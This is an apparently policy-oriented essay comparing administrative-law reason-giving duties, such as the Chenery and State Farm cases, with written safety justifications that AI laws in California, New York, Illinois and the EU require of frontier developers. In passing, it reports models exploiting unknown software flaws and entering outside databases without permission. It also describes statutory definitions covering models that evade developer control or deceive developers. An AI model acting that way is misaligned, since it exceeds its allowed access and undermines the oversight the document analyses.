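# Reason-giving duties in administrative law as a model for justifying AI deployment

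## Why public bodies must give reasons, and how courts check them

Administrative law governs what public bodies may do and how they must do it. In the United States and the European Union, it includes a reason-giving duty, which requires public bodies to explain their decisions in a form that others can check. People harmed by a decision can ask a court to examine those reasons, a process called judicial review. The court may cancel the decision if the reasons are inadequate, but it does not make a new decision itself.

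Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar demand to explain in writing why a model is safe enough to release. Courts have spent some eighty years working out what to expect of an explanation from a body that knows far more about the subject than the judges do. Readers of a developer's explanation face the same difficulty, because the developer knows far more about the model than they do.

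### Agencies and the Administrative Procedure Act

Congress creates agencies by statute and gives each a task, such as regulating car safety or the securities markets. An agency can issue a rule, which binds everyone it covers, or an order, which settles a single case. In 1947 the Supreme Court left the choice between the two largely to the agency, partly because an agency may face a problem before it has enough experience to write a general rule.

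Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for making rules, known as notice and comment (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The agency publishes the substance of its proposal and the legal authority for it. Interested people send in data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. In practice the statement is often long, because courts expect an answer to every significant objection. The procedure doesn't apply to military and foreign affairs functions or to general statements of policy. An agency may also skip it for good cause, but must then publish a brief statement of why.

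Section 706, in the U.S. Code, requires a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" challenged agency action that is, among other things, arbitrary or capricious. The court applies this arbitrary-and-capricious standard to the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided, and overlooks errors that did no harm.

Lawyers disagree about how closely courts should examine an agency's reasons. Judges describe the standard of review as narrow and say they may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. Yet since the 1983 *State Farm* case, on seat belts, they have also practised what lawyers call hard-look review. *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*, a series published by The Regulatory Review in January 2026, summarises the doctrine as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice, and not overlook an important aspect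 of the problem. In the series, the law professor Richard Pierce defends the doctrine because he thinks it limits wild swings of policy between administrations. Eric Claeys, also a law professor, wants the Supreme Court to reconsider it because he thinks it often lets judges second-guess choices that belong to politically accountable officials.

### The Chenery rule

A court judges an agency only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule takes its name from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

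Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation plan. While the SEC was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. Its reason was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

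The justices found that courts had forbidden no such thing. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC knew from long experience how they could abuse that position. The Court agreed that the SEC might have acted on this basis. But the SEC had not, and the Court measured the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

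Justice Frankfurter's opinion gives two reasons for the rule. Congress had entrusted the judgement to the SEC, so a court that upheld the order for some other policy reason would be making the SEC's judgement for it. Courts also cannot review a decision without knowing its basis. They are less strict with legislatures and lower courts. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason.

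Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that the SEC's purpose was clear enough and that making it use more words would teach the Court nothing more. Later events partly supported him. The SEC reconsidered the matter, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order in an opinion by Justice Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters. Six years after the original order, the managers were no better off, but they now had an argument they could contest. The SEC had explained how control of a reorganisation tempts managers to drive down the price at which the public sells, and why it thought proof of bad intent unnecessary.

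The rule binds senior officials as well as lawyers. In 2017 Elaine Duke, then acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Her only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, with the decision already under challenge, her successor Kirstjen Nielsen issued a second memorandum that added policy reasons. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts refused to consider the added reasons. He explained that an agency whose reasons fall short can either elaborate on its original reasons or take a new decision, with new reasons, and follow whatever procedure a new decision requires. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule restrains what lawyers may argue in court, not what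 agencies may do. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", because people who contest a decision should not have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

### Remand and vacatur

A court that finds the reasons inadequate usually sends the decision back to the agency (remand) and cancels it in the meantime (vacatur). The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) distinguishes vacatur, which strips a decision of legal effect, from an injunction, which orders people to do or stop doing something. To get an injunction, the challenger must win on the law and also show a harm that no other remedy would cure. For vacatur, proof that the decision was unlawful is normally enough. Vacatur may affect one company if the decision was a permit, or millions of borrowers if it was a rule on student loans.

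Sometimes a court remands a decision to the agency but leaves it in force. According to *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, this practice emerged in the 1970s in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many agency cases. The concern was that a minor mistake could derail an important regulatory scheme. The court's later test weighs how serious the defects are against how much disruption vacating, or cancelling, the decision would cause. The D.C. Circuit (2020) applied this test to the rates the Coast Guard had set for ship pilots on the Great Lakes. Parts of the rule lacked support in the record, but the court let the rule stand, while calling this course "the exception rather than the rule". The choice matters for safety rules because vacatur removes the protection while the agency rewrites its explanation.

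Courts' power to cancel a rule for everyone is now in doubt. The Department of Justice has argued since 2018 that to "set aside" a rule means only to disregard it between the parties to the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court curbed nationwide injunctions but did not decide whether courts may vacate rules. A federal court in Maine held in December 2025 that the ruling does not limit relief under the APA, as the law firm Crowell reports in *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*. The law professor Ilan Wurman finds that the two 1938 statutes that first let courts set regulations aside both sharply confined that power, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (2026). The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the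 government wins, a company's successful challenge to a badly reasoned rule may free only that company from the rule.

### The European counterparts

The EU's duty to give reasons comes from its treaties rather than a single statute like the APA. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This includes legislation, which is why EU regulations open with numbered recitals. Congress has no equivalent duty. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives individuals a right to good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse individual measure, access to their own file, and reasons for the decision. According to the article *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, the duty to give reasons is meant to enable individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them.

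Challengers bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty. Private parties can do so only against acts that are addressed to them or concern them closely enough, and they normally have two months. The permitted grounds include breach of an essential procedural requirement, and a missing or unintelligible statement of reasons counts as such a breach. A complaint that the reasons are clear but wrong is a separate matter. If the decision depends on a complex technical judgement, the court then asks whether the institution made a manifest error of assessment, and annuls only if the evidence makes the judgement implausible. The EU courts have refined this test in disputes over products such as antibiotics and pesticides. An institution that loses must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. These may include a fresh decision to the same effect, and the two systems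 are similar on this point.

### What reasons are supposed to achieve

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in the legal literature. Giving reasons improves decisions, because officials who expect to write their reasons down decide more slowly and avoid choices that would be hard to defend. It also makes it possible to contest a decision and have it reviewed, shows respect for the people affected, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

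The legal theorist Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the decision-maker in later cases. If a developer releases a model "because it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon", that reason also bears on whether it should release the next model. Jerry Mashaw, another legal theorist, argued that giving reasons is a matter of respect, writing that to coerce people without giving reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". This holds even where no appeal is possible, because people who know the reasons can still criticise them in public.

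The standing doubt about reason-giving duties is that officials may decide first and write the reasons afterwards. The Chenery rule stops an agency from changing its reasons once someone has sued, but it cannot show that the original reasons led to the decision, and the SEC's second order is consistent with the agency having decided first. How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. A challenger can still attack a reason written after the fact, a court can still test it, and its author is still committed to it. Such a reason cannot improve the decision it explains, although officials may have decided better because they knew they would have to write one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are tentative about that last effect ("there might also be a psychological pressure") and support it with legal scholarship, not measurements.

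They object, however, to explanations that AI systems produce for their own outputs. They argue that reason-giving works by putting pressure on human decision-makers, who worry about reputation, colleagues and reversal on appeal, and that a machine has no such worries. The objection does not apply to a company's written reasons for releasing a model, because people make that decision.

### Deployment justifications and safety cases

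A deployment justification is a written account of why releasing or using an AI model is acceptably safe. It can take many forms. The most demanding is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four components:

- objectives, for example that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million;
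- arguments that the system meets the objectives, such as that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm even if it tries;
- evidence for the arguments, such as test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave;
- scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access and which safeguards are running.

A test report alone or a checklist of good practice does not qualify, because neither explains why the results show that the system is acceptably safe. The author also carries the burden of proof, so readers are to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. In judicial review, the burden is mostly on the challenger, who must show what is wrong with the agency's decision.

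British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and aviation, defence and other industries adopted it later. Practitioners mostly think it works, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept the method but criticise the AI version of it. They write that an aerospace engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as one step among many, whereas safety cases for frontier AI tend to start once the model exists and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing alarming. They warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps what the company has already built. Lawyers have a similar doubt about reasons written after a decision, but here the doubt applies to an earlier stage. Even if a release decision follows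 faithfully from the written reasons, those reasons may have had no influence on how anyone trained the model.

### Two analogies and five questions

Administrative law can serve as a model for justifying AI deployment in two ways, which are easily confused. In the first, the developer takes the agency's role and must defend its reasons for releasing an AI model to a reviewer. In the second, the agency is an AI regulator, which must give reasons when it permits, restricts or exempts an AI model.

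Reason-giving duties already apply directly to regulators, since an American agency or an EU institution that takes a reviewable decision about AI comes under the APA or Article 296. Extending these duties to developers needs more argument. A company does not exercise power delegated by a legislature, so Frankfurter's first ground for the Chenery rule, that a court must not make a judgement Congress gave to someone else, does not obviously apply. His second ground readily applies, because a reviewer cannot check undisclosed reasons. Both cases can arise over a single model. If a regulator rejects a developer's safety case, it has reviewed the developer's reasons and must now defend its own in court.

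Five questions make it possible to compare an order about preferred shares with the release of an AI model.

1. Who must give reasons? Under the APA it is the agency. For a safety case it is the developer, which usually stands to earn money from the release.
2. On what record? An American court looks at what the agency had before it when it decided. A developer selects the evidence for its own safety case, and outsiders may be unable to tell what it left out.
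3. Which objections must the reasons answer? Notice and comment lets any interested person raise one. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer writes, a reviewer checks and a decision-maker decides, with no stage for the public.
4. Who reviews? Judges are independent of the agency but seldom trained in its subject. A safety-case reviewer may have the training and be on the developer's payroll.
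5. What follows if the reasons fail? A public body faces remand, vacatur or annulment. For a developer it depends on what a statute, a regulator or the company's own policy attaches to the failure, and if none of them attaches anything, the company can release the model regardless.

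## What AI laws now require developers to justify in writing

Under four laws, what frontier developers write about the risks of their models has legal consequences. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The three American laws require developers to describe how they handle risk. Only the EU regime calls for an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, through a code of practice that companies can decline to sign.

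### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

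A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it regards a capability as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews all of this when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer picks the thresholds, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk. But once the framework is public, failing to comply with it is itself a violation, so the developer is bound by what it wrote, much as Schauer thought people should be bound by the reasons they give. The developer can still change the framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it may deploy a model under the new terms before explaining them.

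A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

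The Act requires developers to justify changing the framework or redacting a document, but not to justify releasing the model. A developer could report its test results and safeguards accurately and comply without ever arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

A developer's internal use of a model does not count as deployment. For internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

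A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act has no procedure for contesting a redaction.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly relied on a test later shown to be faulty would probably have a defence, but it might not if its own staff had told it the test was broken.

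Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The penalty applies only to large developers, although some of the duties also apply to smaller ones. Nobody in the state government has to approve a release, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop one because the developer's reasons are poor.

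### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's text more closely. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish their safety protocols, including risk assessments, and to report critical incidents to the state (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. New York also adds an oversight office, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) identifies as its contribution to the state laws. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

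The bill that New York's legislature first passed went further and would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that test would have had to examine why the developer thought the risk reasonable. The final version dropped the ban. It also dropped a requirement for outside audits, "after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

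Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The act copies most of the California model, requiring a published framework, transparency reports for new models, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the act's significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

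The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a vague or undemanding framework makes the audit easier to pass. The developer also hires the auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen had the same incentive to protect its reputation when it approved those books, so the example also shows that the incentive can fail.

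### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that disagrees can send the Commission arguments for an exception, and the Commission may reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated.

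Article 55 requires the company to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify what a written explanation should contain. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

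A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it defines tiers, usually based on a model's capabilities, and adds a safety margin because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. It commits to proceeding with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

It then writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, although the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days over the full one if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Under the heading of reasons for proceeding, the report must contain:

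- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input.

The company also attaches reports from independent evaluators, or explains why there are none, and revises the whole document if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously weakened. The document is close to the safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe, with the company's own acceptance criteria as the objectives. The company has to defend those criteria to officials.

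The public sees much less of this reasoning than the EU's AI Office does. Signatories to the EU's code of practice publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California law guarantees the public a summary of the test results, while the AI Office also receives the developer's argument.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission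 proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, but the proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

The AI Office does not license models before release. But if the Commission restricts a model, it must give reasons for its decision under Article 296, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU courts.

### The four laws and the five questions

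| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives reasons? | Mainly large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Mainly large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| On what record? | The developer's framework and summaries, with redactions | The developer's published protocols and its incident reports | As in California, plus an annual audit from 2028 | A model report with evaluations; the AI Office can demand more |
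| Answering which objections? | None from the public; staff who raise concerns get updates | None from the public | None from the public; the auditor tests compliance | None from the public; the AI Office can put questions |
| Before which reviewer? | The Attorney General, then a court | An oversight office and the Attorney General | An auditor whom the developer hires | The AI Office, then the EU courts |
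| With what consequence? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | Fines up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |

### Whether an outsider can object

None of these laws requires a developer to answer objections from the public, the way an American agency must under notice and comment. SB 53 comes closest, because its transparency report must give people a way to communicate with the developer, but the developer has no duty to reply. Anyone may also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A transparency report published at the moment of release also leaves no time for an objection to affect the decision.

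In California, employees are the only objectors who are owed a response. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response to the concern. Directors and officers see these disclosures at least quarterly, except where the complaint is about them. An employee can also go to the Attorney General and sue over retaliation. The channel is a useful check because safety staff are well placed to know what a summary leaves out, but it depends on someone inside the company disagreeing strongly enough to use it.

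In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk. The office may then question the developer, but a complaint or alert doesn't give whoever made it a right to the developer's answer.

Contesting the reasons in court is harder still. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or broken commitments. An accurate summary of an unconvincing assessment is not grounds for a suit. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison somewhat overstates the protection the AI laws offer, because investors whom a company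 has misled can sue it themselves. Investors can also limit their risk by selling their shares, an option that people at risk from a biological weapon don't have.

### A year of SB 53

The California law rests on an approach that supporters call "trust but verify", first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, reviews the first year. It reports that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, including cases where models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The study recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure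 that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic questions as still open, such as how detailed a framework should be.

Since the study, one contributor has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. These organisations have a stake in the study's conclusions, which is a reason for some care with the contributors' broadly favourable view of the law, though they are frank about what the law lacks.

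The gap in incident reporting is the most concrete problem so far. It is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a report, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Those incidents include an attack, involving OpenAI, on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The difficulty comes from how the law defines a reportable incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's systems without injuring anyone and fit none of these categories. Much of what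 the public knows about such episodes comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

An incident is often the best evidence that a written justification was wrong. If the state never learns of the incident, the Attorney General has little evidence to challenge the company's account. SB 53 itself gives no agency routine access to the tests behind a company's summary.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure without prior approval argue mainly from uncertainty. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in rules that do not work by acting early, or leave people exposed by waiting. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to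 keep up. Disclosure also requires little that is new from the leading companies. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Some may still resist compulsory disclosure on free-speech grounds.

Critics reply that the laws are modest because the companies helped make them so. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. New York's loss of its audit clause fits the same pattern. But Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying campaign against the Illinois law, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

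Uncertainty is a good argument against fixed technical limits, which might be obsolete within a year, but a much weaker one against a duty to give reasons. A company can explain why it considers a risk acceptable even if the state has not decided what level of risk is acceptable. The European code already calls for this explanation. California could require it in the transparency report and still let developers set every threshold.

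### The California bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 California lawmakers introduced several bills that would go beyond disclosure. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical incident would expand to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.

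The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, which the bill redefines as companies spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike Illinois auditors, these evaluators would not depend on the company for their next contract. Working on site should also let them see more than a published summary contains. California had already taken some first steps in 2026 with two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

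State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more drastic. It would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses both bills. In *RTFB* (2026), he says AB 1 brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", but he expects "very good objections" to the main provisions of SB 27 and would not have supported such a bill a year earlier. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving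 AI.

AB 1 and SB 27 would both give the Office of Emergency Services, which now receives documents, the power to make decisions. Under AB 1, it could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Under SB 27, it could control the pace of development. A developer subject to such a decision would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court, where the office would have to defend its own reasons.

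## Seat belts: withdrawing a safety rule without good reasons

Regulators can withdraw safety rules, and often do so after an election. The leading American case on what they must explain when they do is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in every new car. In 2026, legal scholars debated whether courts should keep the hard-look review that grew out of the case.

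### The rule and its withdrawal

In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards for cars, a job the secretary passed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Standard 208 required seat belts from 1967, but too few people wore them. The regulators turned to passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. The two types were the airbag and the automatic belt, which stays attached to the door and closes around the occupant.

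Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, counted about 60 notices in which officials imposed, amended, dropped and revived the passive-restraint requirement. For a time, manufacturers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the standards from requiring or permitting it. Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976 because he expected the public to resist that too. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it within months, to take effect first for large cars in the 1982 model year. Manufacturers could comply with either airbags or automatic belts. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

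In February 1981, a month after Ronald Reagan became president, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the matter, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA withdrew the requirement that October. It still believed in the technology, but manufacturers had changed their plans since 1977, when NHTSA had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 they intended to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a 5 percentage point rise in belt use. According to the appeals court, belt use had to rise by 13 points to justify the rule's cost. NHTSA thought it unreasonable to spend about $1 billion on such a doubtful benefit, and feared that a useless rule would turn the public against safety regulation.

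State Farm, a car insurer, and an association of other insurers challenged the withdrawal. The manufacturers argued that courts should treat a withdrawal as leniently as a refusal to make a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an existing rule reflects the agency's earlier judgement about how best to carry out the law. The Court presumed against "changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record", whether they loosened or tightened regulation.

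### The four grounds

Under *State Farm*, a decision is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
- gave an explanation so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

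Most of White's objections concern things that NHTSA failed to consider, though he did not work through the list item by item. The clearest example was a rule requiring airbags. If people would detach the belts, NHTSA had a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, and it still believed that airbags worked. Yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed requiring them. In court, the rule's opponents suggested that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might object. Under the Chenery rule, the Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them. White added that an agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss this one because airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the rule it was abandoning.

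NHTSA had also neglected the continuous belt, which stays attached but spools out so that the wearer can escape after a crash. It had dismissed this belt together with the interlock, saying that people fear being trapped and resent being forced to buckle up. But in 1978 it had accepted General Motors' assurance that people could get out of such a belt easily, and a continuous belt, unlike the interlock, doesn't stop a car from starting. NHTSA could change its mind about the belt if it explained why.

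It was harder to decide whether NHTSA's explanation ran counter to the evidence. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 34 per cent with manual belts and 84 per cent with automatic ones. In 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, it rose from 34 to 72 per cent. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were unusual. The 1980 Chevettes had no interlock, and use still rose from 31 to 70 per cent, which weakens the first objection. But the Court let NHTSA decide how far the results applied to other drivers, because judges should be most hesitant to intrude on such expert questions.

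The Court faulted NHTSA for overlooking inertia. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. NHTSA's own surveys found that many people went without belts because they forgot or found them a bother, and that many others wore them occasionally. White thought there were grounds to expect this second group to wear automatic belts much more often. He concluded only that NHTSA had to address this possibility, not that usage would rise.

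NHTSA came closest to relying on an improper factor when it accepted what the manufacturers had decided to install. The U.S. Supreme Court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade. Congress had passed the safety law because manufacturers were not responsive enough to safety concerns, so their choice of a poor belt could not justify dropping the rule. The Court allowed NHTSA to weigh costs and public acceptance, provided it remembered that Congress had put safety first.

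NHTSA lost even though the Court never found the agency's conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise, and no one had shown that the rule was worth keeping.

### Uncertainty as a reason

The manufacturers also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits is enough to justify withdrawing it. The Court accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that an agency may act on its judgement without direct proof. But the agency cannot just recite that the matter is uncertain. It must explain the evidence it has, connect that evidence to its choice and, in general, say why it is withdrawing the rule instead of first looking for more evidence.

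The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA and said in a footnote that the agency had enough reason to suspend the requirement in the meantime, but not to cancel it. According to a later Justice Department brief, the secretary of transportation then adopted a new passive-restraint rule, phased in over four years from September 1986. Unlike the SEC after *Chenery*, the Department of Transportation reached a different result the second time, but cars went without the protection for several more years.

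### Rehnquist on elections

Justice Rehnquist, joined by three colleagues, agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it rejected airbags and continuous belts. He dissented on detachable belts because he thought the agency's explanation, "while by no means a model", was adequate. NHTSA had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little but had judged the increase not worth the cost.

He also said that the change seemed to come from the election of a president from another party. He called an election "a perfectly reasonable basis for an executive agency's reappraisal" of its rules, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress has set. One administration may worry more than another about cost or public resistance.

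Rehnquist's argument works best when the dispute is over how much weight to give known costs and benefits. An election result is not evidence of how many people will detach a belt, and it does not replace a missing analysis. Rehnquist himself voted to send the airbag question back to the agency.

### When a change needs a fuller explanation

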